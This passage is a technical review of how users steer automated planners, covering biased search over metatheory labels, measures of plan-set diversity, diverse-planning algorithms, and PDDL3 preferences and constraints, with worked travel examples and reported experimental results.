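The rule is simple enough to run at every choice in a long plan, but it has consequences that a user might not expect.

A search biased toward an interval does not distinguish between the options inside it. A traveller who asks for the upper half of affordability is as likely to get a taxi as a bus, even though the bus is the cheapest option. Anyone who wants the cheapest option has to ask for a narrower interval.

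The score jumps sharply between just outside an interval and just inside it, which puts compromises at a disadvantage. For example, a minibus rated 0.45 on both affordability and comfort would miss both intervals of the cheap and comfortable region by 0.05 and score −0.1. The limousine, the most expensive land transport, scores 0.5 because its comfort earns a full point. Many travellers who ask for "cheap and comfortable" would prefer the minibus.

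An option without a label scores 0, which is higher than the score of any option outside the chosen region. If the user asks for the upper half of affordability, a hotel labelled Expensive has a value of 0.25 and scores −0.25. If nobody has labelled the most expensive hotel in town, it scores 0 and the planner tries it first. Myers argues that when a program is generating different plans, an error in the metatheory only means that the program misses a chance to show the user an interesting kind of variation. That is fair when the user wants variety, but a missing label does more harm when the user wants something specific.

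Two opposite regions can also lead to the same choice. The taxi ties for first place in both the cheap and comfortable region and the expensive and uncomfortable one. When the program picks that pair of regions, there is a one in four chance that both plans use a taxi. Accommodation has a similar problem, since a motel has a value of 0.5 on both measures. If the boundary counts as part of both halves, the motel scores 2 in all four regions.

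A bias only reorders the options, so it doesn't exclude any plan. The soft enforcement of advice that Myers proposed is similar in this respect, but a bias also ranks options outside the interval by how far they are from it.

### Measuring the spread of a set

To test the method, Myers and Lee measured how well a small set of plans covers the possibilities. They used two statistics, both based on the straight-line distance between the plans' scores on the evaluation criteria.

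Dispersion is the average distance between pairs of plans in the set. A set of n plans has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

Disp = Σ Dist(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) / (n(n − 1)/2), summing over all pairs with i < j

Proximity looks at every point in the space of possible scores and measures the distance from there to the nearest plan in the set:

Prox = average over all points e of minᵢ Dist(e, Pᵢ)

High dispersion means the plans lie far apart, which helps a user who wants to know the limits of what is possible. Low proximity means most points have a plan nearby, so one plan is likely to be close to what the user has in mind. Myers and Lee wanted both, but the two can conflict.

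Two plans compared only on cost illustrate the conflict between dispersion and proximity. If one plan has the lowest possible cost and the other the highest, their scores are 0 and 1. The dispersion is 1, the maximum, and the proximity, which is the average distance from a point to the nearer plan, is 0.25. If the plans score 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the dispersion falls to 0.5, but the proximity improves to 0.125. This second pair is more useful for a traveller with ordinary tastes. If both plans score 0.5, the dispersion is 0 but the proximity is 0.25, the same as for the two extremes, so neither measure is enough by itself.

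Proximity has another weakness as an estimate of how close the set comes to a user's ideal plan. It averages over the whole space of scores, including combinations that no plan can achieve, such as covering the greatest distance in the least time for the least money. A set can therefore score worse because it is far from these impossible combinations.

Later researchers kept the general idea. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, define the diversity of a set much like dispersion. But they wanted to avoid writing a metatheory, as did Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*.

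### The experiment

Myers and Lee ran their test in the travel domain, using SIPE-2. The planner had to choose itineraries, schedules, accommodation, forms of transport and carriers for business and holiday trips, and its plans had between 2 and 14 actions. They compared four strategies:

- biases on affordability and time efficiency
- biases on affordability and comfort
- biases on all three of these measures
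- no biases, with every choice of operator and object made at random

For each strategy they generated 800 sets of plans, 100 of each size from two plans to nine. They scored each finished plan by cost, duration and distance covered. To scale the scores from 0 to 1, they needed a minimum and a maximum for each criterion. They could derive the minimum from the domain, but the plan space was too large to find the true maximum, so they took the highest value among several thousand plans and added about 5 percent. They estimated proximity on a grid of 1,000 points, with ten along each criterion.

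The biased sets had significantly higher dispersion and lower proximity than the random ones for sets of two to six plans. The paper attributes this to "the two biasing methods" but reports testing three, and does not explain the discrepancy. Above six plans the advantage shrank, though the biased sets were no worse than the random ones. The method therefore works best for the small sets that Myers and Lee intended.

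The results of the biased strategies also varied much less from one set of plans to the next, which Myers and Lee considered even more significant than the better averages. A user asks for only one set. Random choices sometimes produce three nearly identical trips, and a user who sees only those could easily conclude that nothing else is available. The biased strategies rarely produced such sets.

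The tapering probably occurs because there are too few options to rank. Most categories in the printed part of the metatheory have two or three features, and the largest has six. Nine regions cannot each have a different instruction about whether to travel by air, land or water. Random sets, however, cover more of the space as they grow because they contain more plans.

The average distance between plans that Myers and Lee give as a baseline for their charts, 0.58, is slightly too low. It is one third of the maximum distance with three criteria, which is √3, or about 1.73. But two points picked at random from a unit cube are about 0.66 apart on average, so a dispersion of 0.6 would be slightly below the average for evenly scattered plans, not slightly above it. The error doesn't affect the comparison between the strategies.

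A bigger limitation is that random choice is the weakest serious baseline, and Myers and Lee dismiss a stronger one, hill climbing, without testing it. In hill climbing, a program keeps generating plans until they differ enough on some evaluation function. Myers and Lee object that generating many plans takes a lot of computation, and that people find it hard to say what makes a plan good in a complex domain. These objections are reasonable for an air campaign but less convincing for a trip whose price, duration and length a program can add up, as it did in the experiment.

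### Spread and aim

The experiment shows that biases spread out a set of plans, but not whether each plan was in the region its biases described, which is what matters to someone who asks for a cheap trip.

Dispersion cannot settle the question because it ignores which plan came from which region. If every plan from the affordable region had been the most expensive in its set, and every plan from the expensive region the cheapest, the distances between the plans would have been the same, and so would the dispersion and the proximity. The paper does not report how often the plan biased toward high affordability was the cheaper one, which would have been an easy and direct test on the same plans.

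It reports that affordability correlates strongly with cost, which suggests that the affordable plans were usually cheaper. The correlation is quite weak for other pairs of measures and criteria. Comfort has no counterpart among the criteria. The experiment scored plans in dollars, hours and kilometres, so it did not test whether the plans biased toward comfort were more comfortable. The strategy that used affordability and comfort still produced a good spread in cost, time and distance.

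Even when a measure reflects its criterion well, the whole plan can do poorly on that criterion, because the planner scores each choice separately. Suppose a traveller asks for the upper half of affordability and needs somewhere to sleep in a small town. A hotel beside the station costs $70, and a campsite 15 kilometres away costs $20. Hotels rank lowest on affordability and score −0.5, while campsites rank highest and score 1, so the planner chooses the campsite. No bus goes there, so the traveller has to take a taxi, which costs $30 each way. The taxi is in the upper half of affordability for land transport, so it also scores 1, but the campsite and taxi together cost $80, which is $10 more than the hotel.

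| Plan | Scores for affordability | Accommodation | Taxis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campsite and two taxi rides | 1 and 1 | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| Hotel, on foot from the station | −0.5 for the hotel | $70 | $0 | $70 |

The campsite plan is the more expensive one, even though every choice in it got the highest score available. Each ranking is correct on its own, since campsites are cheaper than hotels and taxis are cheaper than limousines. But the cost of the taxi depended on the choice of campsite, and the planner ignored that cost when it scored the campsite.

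The planner will not detect the mistake, because it backtracks only when it reaches a dead end, not when a plan is expensive. Some operators also force it to choose an object early. This simplifies its reasoning about constraints, but the planner then picks the campsite when even less of the plan is settled.

The scores also don't reflect how much each choice matters. On a long journey, a flight might cost $900 and the shuttle to the airport $15, but a good score counts as much when choosing the shuttle as when choosing the flight. This is a problem when the planner can't find an affordable option for everything, because the scores don't steer it toward saving money on the flight rather than on the shuttle. The even spacing makes this worse, because moving up one place in a ranking always counts the same, whether it saves $2 or $200.

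Myers and Lee propose a partial remedy as future work. After finishing the plan for one region, the program could use that plan's scores on the evaluation criteria to adjust the remaining regions. They intended this to improve the coverage of the set, but the same feedback could also help a user who wants one particular kind of plan. If the campsite trip cost too much, the program could run the planner again with a different bias or with the campsite moved down the order. This would require the kind of evaluation function that biases were supposed to make unnecessary, though a rough one might be enough.

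### Aiming at one region

The experiment aimed to cover everything, so its biases spanned the full range of each measure. Users will often want only part of that range. Myers and Lee give the example of overseas holidays of low to medium affordability. In what they call focused biasing, the user selects part of each measure's range, and the program divides only that part into intervals. If the user wanted three plans from the lower two thirds of affordability, each region would get an interval two ninths of the full range wide, and none would include the cheapest trips.

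The user can aim at a single region by asking for one plan and leaving the marked portions uncut. This breaks the tie between the taxi and the car. Suppose the traveller wants a cheap trip with a little comfort and marks off affordability from 0.6 to 1 and comfort from 0.4 to 1. The taxi lies inside both intervals and scores 2. The car and the shuttle each miss one interval by 0.2 and score 0.8, and the other options score lower. If the traveller cares more about comfort and marks off affordability from 0.4 to 1 and comfort from 0.8 to 1, the car scores 2 and nothing else scores above 0.6.

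To choose those numbers well, the traveller has to know roughly what values the options have. Someone who knows that a taxi's values are 0.6 and 0.4 could just as well give the advice "take a taxi". Biases save effort when the same intervals apply to many different choices. The intervals that select the taxi also rank the motel first among places to stay, with a score of 0.9, against 0.6 for the campsite and 0.4 for the hotel. In a plan of 14 actions, two intervals can replace a dozen instructions, including some about operators the user has never heard of.

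The narrower the interval, the more often nothing lies inside it, and the planner then ranks everything by distance from it. This order is usually sensible, but the user has less control than they might expect from setting precise numbers. Each bias also has to use one unbroken interval, so a traveller who would enjoy either a campsite or a grand hotel, but nothing in between, has to set up two regions and ask for two plans.

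Biases work best for exploring. Myers and Lee expected people to treat the plans as starting points to refine with advice. A traveller might ask for three trips that differ in affordability and time efficiency, discover that flying saves only two hours, and then tell the planner to use the train. The three plans helped the traveller decide, even if the "cheap" one was not the cheapest available.

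### When a hard constraint is needed

Biases only order the planner's options, so they cannot enforce a requirement. Myers describes a user who wants plans in a certain range of cost and time "while insisting on traveling by airplane". Biases can handle the range, within the limits already described, but if every flight leads to a dead end, a biased planner moves on to the train or the boat and presents the result as a normal plan. To ensure that any plan uses a flight, the user needs strict advice, and the biases then rank only the flights.

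The same applies to any condition that a plan must meet to be useful. For example, a wheelchair user can't take a route that ranks high on accessibility but contains one flight of stairs. Strict advice can rule out such routes if every operator has the correct label, because a route is step-free when each of its parts is.

A budget is different because it applies to the combination of choices. A trip for less than $500 may include a $300 flight or a $300 hotel, but not both. A bias on affordability can't enforce this limit, however narrow its interval, so the planner needs a constraint on the total cost, which requires actual prices in the domain model.

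*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole regions, which it defines by features of the finished plan. Each feature is one axis of a grid, and each cell is one kind of plan. In the paper's example, rovers collect soil and rock samples and take images. One axis is the order of these tasks, and the other is the number of rovers the plan uses. No single choice of operator fixes either feature, so a label on an operator could not capture it.

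Their program translates the planning task into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when there is a plan of a given length. It adds formulas that compute each feature from the plan's actions, so any solution gives both a plan and the cell it belongs to. To get a different kind of plan, the program forbids the cells it has already found and solves the formula again. A user who wants one particular kind can require that cell instead. If the formula then has no solution, the cell contains no plan of that length, which biasing the search can never prove.

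Such certainty makes the search much harder. Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on 1,450 tasks, with half an hour for each, and compared it with an established planner that produces many plans, from which they selected a set covering as many cells as possible. These are the results when they asked for five plans per task:

| | Cell-based program | Established planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, shortest plans only | 213 | 559 |
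| Tasks solved, plans up to twice the shortest length | 65 | 603 |
| Different cells found on the 183 tasks that both solved, shortest plans only | 812 | 653 |

Five plans for each of 183 tasks could reach at most 915 cells. The cell-based program reached 89 percent of that maximum and its rival 71 percent. The cell-based program had clearly better coverage where it worked, but it often failed to work at all. Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute this mainly to their simple way of writing the formulas, which becomes unwieldy as tasks grow, and expect better encodings to help. A bias, by comparison, adds only the work of ranking the options at each choice.

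Whole-plan regions also need features that a program can compute. In *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues generated different ways to get through part of a Super Mario level, with one cell for killing at least one enemy and another for avoiding them all. They considered adding the number of coins collected or the final score, but found those values hard to read from the game. They also note that their method requires work to design and implement the features. Biases similarly require a metatheory.

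Another of their cases shows that a plan can fall in the right cell and still disappoint the user. They produced alternative land-use plans for the town of St Andrews and sorted them by sustainability and diversity scores. Both plans they present rank high on sustainability, though one turns some green space into commercial and facility areas. Replacing a park with shops doesn't change the score, because they define sustainability as the combined share of land given to green space, shops and public facilities.

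## Generating a range of plans to choose from

A person can also steer a planner by asking for several plans and picking one. This suits people who can't say in advance what they want but recognise it when they see it, like the scientists who planned for the Mars rovers. Nguyen, Do and colleagues point out in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (2012) that not knowing a user's preferences is different from assuming they have none. Like Myers and Lee, they aim for a small set of plans.

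The planner therefore has to pick a handful of plans from what may be millions. Myers and Lee did this with biases, which require a metatheory. Most later programs, known as diverse planners, instead use a measure of the distance between plans.

### Two kinds of distance

Coman and Muñoz-Avila distinguish quantitative from qualitative measures of the distance between plans. A quantitative measure uses only what is already in the domain model. A common one counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. A qualitative measure uses knowledge of which differences matter in the domain. In a model of ancient warfare, for instance, a quantitative measure treats attacking with a battering ram, attacking with a catapult and building fortifications as equally different. A qualitative measure can take into account that rams and catapults are both siege engines, used to attack, while fortifications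 are for defence.

The two measures can disagree about whole plans, as in these three:

| Plan | Actions | Actions not shared with the ram plan | Qualitative distance from the ram plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ram | March to the gate, cut timber, build a ram, attack with it | – | – |
| Catapult | March to the ridge, quarry stone, build a catapult, attack with it | 8 | 0 |
| Palisade | March to the gate, cut timber, build a palisade, guard it | 4 | 1 |

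If a commander has seen the ram plan and asks for something different, a planner using the quantitative measure offers the catapult plan, while one that separates attack from defence offers the palisade plan.

Quantitative measures have the advantage that they work in any domain without extra knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues use one that compares the sets of actions A(p) and A(q) in two plans:

distance(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

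They use probability to argue for showing a user different plans. Suppose there are five plans, of which the user would love two, find two acceptable and dislike one. If a program shows two plans that the user likes equally, the chance that they include a favourite is 1/2. If the user likes the two plans to different degrees, the chance is 3/4. To apply this without knowing the user's tastes, they assume that plans with different actions are less likely to please the user equally. That assumption fails for the ram and the catapult.

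### Putting distance into the search

Coman and Muñoz-Avila wanted plans that differed qualitatively, without having to write a full metatheory. They modified FF, a planner that guides its search with an estimate (a heuristic) of how much work remains to reach the goal. FF makes this estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything.

The modified planner finds its first plan in the usual way. While building each later plan, it takes the actions chosen so far and adds the solution to the easier problem, which gives a rough draft of the finished plan. It measures how far this draft is from the plans it already has, then takes the step with the highest score:

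score = (1 − α) × average distance from earlier plans − α × estimated remaining work

When α, a number between 0 and 1, is low, the plans differ more, but the planner fails on more problems.

This formula works with any distance measure. For Wargus, a strategy game, Coman and Muñoz-Avila wrote a qualitative measure that sets the distance between two plans to 1 if they attack with different types of unit and 0 otherwise. They played the plans in the game and counted how many different scores each set of four plans produced. Over five scenarios, with three sets for each, the qualitative measure gave an average of 3.2 different scores, compared with 2.3 for the quantitative measure and 1.1 for a planner that made some of its choices at random.

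Playing the plans is a better test than checking them with the same formula that produced them. The test still favoured the qualitative measure somewhat, because the game deducts different numbers of points for losing different types of unit. The rule also covers only one distinction, so it doesn't help a player who wants to compare routes or timing.

### Plans that only look different

Coman and Muñoz-Avila noticed that the quantitative version tended to add unnecessary actions to its plans. For example, a truck can drive back and forth between two depots, and each extra trip increases the plan's distance from one without such trips.

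Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, measured how common this is. They asked several planners for up to 1,000 plans per problem in five competition domains and checked the results in two ways. Their uniqueness test discards a plan if it only reorders the actions of another plan or adds actions to it. Their parsimony ratio compares a plan with the shortest plan that uses only its own actions, so a ratio of 0.5 means that half of the actions were unnecessary. These are the results for Depot, a domain about moving crates:

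| Planner | Plans | Unique plans | Average parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the method of Coman and Muñoz-Avila | 1,848 | 54 | 0.93 |
| Planner of Nguyen and colleagues | 18,038 | 17,991 | 0.53 |
| Random walks | 4,517 | 3,181 | 0.74 |

Almost all the plans from Nguyen and colleagues' planner passed the uniqueness test, yet on average nearly half of their actions achieved nothing. The test detects a plan with useless extra actions only if the shorter plan is also in the set. Some plans in the study had 10 to 30 extra actions, such as lifting a crate and dropping it again. Roberts and colleagues tested Coman and Muñoz-Avila's method without the domain knowledge it was meant to use, so its poor result is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

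In four of the five domains, planners that produced more diverse sets produced worse plans on nearly every problem that allowed a comparison. Random walks gave some of the most diverse sets and the worst plans. Nguyen and colleagues, however, had found random search less diverse than their own method. Roberts and colleagues suspect that padding explains the difference between the two results.

Their remedy is a planner that keeps separate queues of options for quality and diversity and takes from them in turn, instead of adding the two into one score. The diversity queue ranks options by closeness to the goal and uses distance from earlier plans only to break ties. With this queue, average parsimony in Depot rose to about 0.97. *Finding Dominant Plans Using Plan Evaluation Criteria* (Usbeck, Regli and colleagues, 2009) had earlier used a queue for each of the user's concerns, such as cost,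 time and accuracy, in planning searches for roadside bombs. Its display also separated the plans that did best on those concerns from the plans they beat, which leaves the user fewer to consider.

### When the person knows a little

Many users can say which qualities matter to them but not how much. A business traveller may know that time matters more than money without being able to put a price on an hour. Nguyen and colleagues handle this case with the integrated preference function, a measure from operations research that rates a set of plans by how good the user's favourite in the set is likely to be.

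With two attributes, time and cost, the value of a plan p is

V(p, w) = w × time(p) + (1 − w) × cost(p)

where lower is better and w, between 0 and 1, is the unknown importance of time. For each possible w, the user would pick the plan in the set with the lowest V. The integrated preference function averages that lowest value over all w, counting each according to its probability h(w):

IPF(set) = ∫ h(w) × min V(p, w) dw, taking the minimum over plans p in the set

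Nguyen and colleagues give an example with seven plans. If every w is equally likely, the results are:

| Plan | Time | Cost | Best choice when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | Above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | Never |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | Between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | Never (plan 3 is faster and cheaper) |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | Never |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | Never (plan 5 is faster and cheaper) |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | Below 0.67 |

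The set of plans 1, 3 and 7 scores 7.32, where lower is better, and adding the other four would not improve it. With only two plans allowed, plans 1 and 7 score 7.36, so the third plan adds very little. Plan 7 alone scores 8.5. Padding a plan with useless actions doesn't improve the score, because they only add time or cost.

Even a vague statement from the user can change which plan is most likely to be the favourite. If nothing is known about w, plan 7 has a 67 percent chance of being the favourite. If the traveller says that time matters more than cost, w must be above 0.5. Plan 1 then becomes the most likely favourite, at 46 percent, and plan 7 falls to 33 percent.

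The measure has two weaknesses that affect the user's control. First, the assumption that every w is equally likely favours different plans depending on the units. If the times in the table are hours, converting them to minutes raises plan 1's chance of being the favourite from 23 to 95 percent, even though the plans and costs stay the same, so somebody has to choose a sensible scale. Second, a weighted sum can't represent every preference. A traveller who wants the fastest trip within a strict budget of 12 would choose plan 5, which this measure never gives a reason to show.

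### Keeping the plans good

Later planners separate finding plans from choosing among them. *Reshaping Diverse Planning* (Katz and Sohrabi, 2020) sorts the problems grouped under "diverse planning" by whether quality and diversity are each unrestricted, bounded or optimal. The program it presents runs an ordinary fast planner, then rewrites the task so that the plan it found no longer counts as a solution. It repeats this until it has a large pool of plans, then picks a varied subset. It found five plans for 1,143 of 1,276 tasks, while the best older planner did so for 615.

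That program doesn't guarantee that the plans are good. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, in *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning*, added this guarantee by using only plans within a cost limit, such as 20 percent above the lowest possible cost. Their method finds all such plans, ignoring reorderings of the same actions, then looks for a subset of the required size in which every two plans differ enough.

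The goal was to find five plans within that 20 percent limit that were at least 0.15 apart. On 564 of 1,192 tasks, one version of the program either found such a set or proved that none exists. A proof that none exists is also useful to a person, because it means the good plans are all much alike and asking for more is pointless. But 0.15 is a small difference, since two plans can share 85 percent of their actions and still qualify.

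Finding the most varied subset took up to 29 minutes. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the plan that increases variety most, took at most 1.2 seconds. With the 20 percent limit, it found an equally varied subset on about half of the tasks where Katz and colleagues could compare the two.

A cost limit excludes badly padded plans, but it suits only users who judge quality by cost. A limit of 20 percent above the lowest cost would leave only plan 7 of the seven plans above. A traveller in a hurry would never see plan 1, which takes a third as long as plan 7.

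### Who decides what counts as different

The newest planners let people define directly how plans should differ, by extending the grid of plan features that Abdelwahed and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to domains that are easier to simulate than to describe with preconditions and effects. Each feature is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time such as "A before B", and the planner abandons any path that would repeat a kind of plan it has already found.

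A simpler version collects plans without regard to kind. On the 104 tasks where both versions found five plans, the full version found 452 kinds of plan and the simpler one found 252. But the full version was much slower, and it produced five plans for only 108 of 1,358 tasks, compared with 201 for the simpler version.

In this design, a domain expert writes the features that determine which plans count as different, and the end user picks from the results. The expert's features therefore limit the user's options. In one test domain, network security, the planner looks for ways to break into a simulated network so that defenders can close them off. The only feature is the order in which the attacker takes over the machines. Two attacks that follow the same order count as the same kind, even if they exploit different weaknesses, so the defender may see only one of them.

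*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) applies the approach to scenario planning, in which an organisation prepares for several possible futures. The planner has no goal, only a limit on the number of events, and it returns one story for each different outcome on the factors an analyst chose. It doesn't rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

In one test, the factors were which of six countries were at war with each other. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced eight stories, with wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries. These included all three wars that broke out among the six by January 2026. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the paper appeared after the wars had begun. In a second test, on shipping routes, the stories included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and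 the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

A person would have more control if they could change the distance measure after seeing the first set of plans. This takes little computation in Katz and Sohrabi's design, because the program can choose again from the same pool with a different measure. But the pool leaves out some plans. To avoid repeats, the program requires each new plan to include an action that no earlier plan has, or to repeat an action more times than any earlier plan does. If it has already found a trip by train both ways and another by bus both ways, it will not produce one that goes out by train and returns by bus. It also treats plans with the same actions in a different order as one plan. If a traveller wants to see the castle before the museum, and the pool has only a plan with the museum first, changing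 the distance measure will not produce the other order.

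## Preferences and constraints over whole plans

When a traveller asks to see the castle before the museum, no single action can satisfy the request, because it depends on the order of the two visits. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) introduced a standard notation for such requests. They wrote it for the fifth International Planning Competition, because earlier versions of PDDL could express plan quality only in terms of length, duration or resources used.

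### Conditions over time

A plan with n actions passes through n + 1 states, from the initial state s₀ to the final state sₙ. An ordinary goal concerns only sₙ, whereas the new conditions concern the whole sequence. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define five of them, where φ and ψ are statements about a single state:

| Condition | A plan satisfies it if |
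|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during one unbroken stretch at most |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later |

PDDL 3 also has versions with deadlines, for requests such as reaching the hotel within ten hours. Here are two encoded examples, the first for the castle and the second for a traveller who wants to keep at least 15 in cash throughout the trip:

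`(sometime-before (at traveller museum) (at traveller castle))`

`(always (>= (cash) 15))`

The taxi ride to the park breaks the second condition, since paying the driver leaves only 14.50. To check the first condition, a program tests whether every state sᵢ in which the traveller is at the museum has an earlier state sⱼ, with j < i, in which the traveller was at the castle.

The first condition is easy to get wrong. The later event comes first in the formula, so swapping the two places reverses the request. A plan that skips the museum also satisfies the condition, because it has no museum visit to check. A traveller who wants to see both has to add `(sometime (at traveller museum))`.

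These conditions are fixed patterns from linear temporal logic (LTL), in which operators such as "always" and "until" can be nested. For example, "at-most-once φ" means "always, if φ is true, then φ stays true until a point after which it is never true again". Gerevini and Long left out free nesting to make the language easier for the competitors, so some natural requests have no direct form, such as their example of a tourist who wants to spend at least two days in each city. The conditions also describe states and not actions, so "never pay by credit card" works only if the domain model records how the traveller paid.

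### Putting a price on a broken preference

Conditions like these are hard constraints unless the author labels them as preferences. With preferences, the planner minimises a sum:

total = Σ c(a), over the actions a in the plan, + Σ λ(p), over the preferences p that the plan breaks

Here c(a) is the cost of an action and λ(p) is the penalty for breaking a preference. Myers's soft enforcement of advice had no such penalties. Some later planners add moral costs to the same sum.

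Suppose a visitor has two preferences for a day in a city, to see the castle before the museum and to have lunch at a certain café. Breaking the lunch preference costs 4. To see the castle first and still reach the café before it stops serving, the visitor needs a taxi. There are three plans:

| Plan | Fares | Breaks | Total if the castle penalty is 5 | Total if it is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, café, castle | 6 | Castle first | 11 | 14 |
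| Castle, museum | 9 | Lunch | 13 | 13 |
| Castle, café, museum, by taxi | 20 | Neither | 20 | 20 |

With a castle penalty of 5, the planner chooses the first plan. Raising the penalty to 8 gives the second plan the lowest total, so the visitor sees the castle first but gives up lunch, even though the lunch penalty is still 4. The switch happens at 7. Changing the penalty below 7 doesn't affect the plan, and neither does raising it from 8 to 80. To get the third plan, the visitor would also have to raise the lunch penalty above 11. Working out these thresholds requires knowing the fares of all three plans.

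The wording of a preference also affects the penalty for violating it. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, a tour planner should take every tourist to Paris. A single preference covering all the tourists is violated once whether the plan leaves out one person or all thirty, so if one tourist can't go, taking the others doesn't reduce the penalty. With a separate preference for each tourist, the penalty for leaving out all thirty is thirty times the penalty for leaving out one.

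PDDL 3 doesn't measure how badly a plan breaks a preference, so people writing a planning problem have to build a scale out of yes-or-no conditions. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) does this for a problem about buying goods and storing them at a depot. It uses three overlapping preferences, with penalties of 12, 10 and 8. The total penalty is 30 if none of a product is stored, and it falls to 12, 10, 8 and then 0 as the stock rises through four levels. Reaching the first level therefore reduces the penalty by 18 and reaching the second by only 2, which a user who sees only the three penalties would probably not guess.

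Gerevini and Long admit that it can be hard to choose penalties that strike the intended balance. If a condition should always take priority over speed, its penalty has to exceed any possible saving in time, and the author may not know how large that saving could be. Their solution is to squeeze time into a narrow range:

minimise violations of C + (1 − 1/total time)

For any plan that lasts at least one time unit, the second term is between 0 and 1. Breaking C once therefore outweighs any delay, and time matters only when comparing plans that break C equally often.

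Users can also rank alternatives. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) uses the example of Claire, who is tired and hungry. Her first choice is a takeaway, followed by cooking with what she has at home, eating at a restaurant, and cooking after a trip to the shops. Each option has a value for how far it is from ideal, which can be a word such as "good" or "bad" instead of a number. Claire can also put whole preferences in order, so that the planner uses the second only to break ties on the first. She then doesn't have to decide how much of one preference to trade for another, but a tiny improvement on the first outweighs any loss on the second.

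Both approaches assume that people know what they want before they see a plan. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents and found that many wishes emerged or changed during planning. The agents drew them out by asking questions, while the AI tools that the travellers tried in 2024 tended to produce a finished itinerary too early. The sample is small, but the finding fits what Smith saw among the Mars rover scientists. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping preferences visible and adjustable throughout planning. In a planner that uses penalties, this would let the visitor notice that the plan left out lunch and raise the penalty for skipping it.

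A preference can also fail to change the plan because it conflicts with a hard constraint. Wang, Zhang and Mahajan (2026), in *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching*, use PDDL to plan changes to computer networks, where making changes in the wrong order can cut off live traffic. In one real case, experienced operators took a month to plan a change to the connections between two data centres. The planner found a safe order that surprised them, but they noticed that it temporarily reduced the number of equivalent routes. The researchers added a preference against this but got the same plans, because the preference conflicted with a safety condition that no penalty could override.

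### Keeping track during the search

To enforce a condition on the plan's history, a planner has to store the relevant part of that history in the current state. Mantenoglou and colleagues describe how a program can do this automatically by adding variables to the domain model.

The program adds a variable, seen-castle, which starts false and becomes true when the traveller reaches the castle. If the condition is hard, every action that leads to the museum gets seen-castle as a precondition. If it is a preference, the traveller may still go to the museum first, but doing so sets another variable that adds the penalty. A "sometime" condition needs a variable that becomes true when the event happens and must be true at the end. An "always" condition needs no variable, because the program can forbid every action that would break it.

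The same idea works for more complicated LTL formulas. A program can turn each formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as the plan proceeds. Bienvenu and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after every action so it contains only what remains to be done. For example, "visit the castle and the museum" becomes "visit the museum" once the traveller has been to the castle.

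The extra variables can make the model very large. Older programs first write out every action for every combination of objects. In a version of the block-stacking domain where a robot can lift two blocks at once, 1,000 blocks give 999,000 copies of the two-block lift alone. Mantenoglou and colleagues' programs add the variables without making the copies, and produce models that are orders of magnitude smaller.

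Preferences about the final state are simpler. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) shows that a planner needs no special machinery for them. The usual method adds a last step for each preference, in which the planner either confirms at no cost that the preference holds or skips it and incurs a penalty. Any planner that minimises cost can then solve the problem, and such planners did better in tests than planners designed for the net-benefit form. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, had found the opposite when they compared two versions of their own planner. The best possible plan is the same either way, so the choice mainly affects how good a plan the user gets before time runs out.

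Benton and colleagues also point out that when every goal is a preference, doing nothing is a valid plan. It is the best plan if the penalties for unmet preferences are too low to justify the cost of acting.

### Preferences about how to carry out a task

PDDL 3 preferences can refer only to states, which is a particular problem in HTN planning, where people often care about which method the planner uses. In *HTN Planning with Preferences*, Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2009) added three terms to the language. One is true when a given action occurs, another when a task or method starts, and the third when a task or method finishes. Users can then ask the planner never to pay by MasterCard, or to use the rail method when the destination is close.

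A preference about an action can also depend on the task that the action is part of. A traveller might want to pay for a rental car with the credit card that includes collision cover, and for a flight with the one that earns travel points. Both bookings use the same "pay" action, so a preference about that action alone could not distinguish them. Sohrabi and colleagues kept preferences out of the methods so that many users could share one domain model, which was also one of Myers's reasons for a separate metatheory. But preferences in their system refer to methods by name, so a traveller who wants to avoid flying has to know and list every method that involves a flight. Myers's traveller could ban air travel with the single label Air.

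The program tracks these preferences by adding a dummy action at the start and end of each relevant method to switch a variable on and off. The planner searches quickly for a first plan and then looks for better ones. It calculates an optimistic total for every partial plan by assuming that the plan will satisfy every preference it still can. If that total is no better than the best finished plan's, the planner abandons the partial plan. Suppose the city visitor has set the castle penalty at 8 and the planner already has a plan that costs 13. The planner can drop any partial plan that goes to the museum first and already includes 5 in fares, because that plan will cost at least 13.

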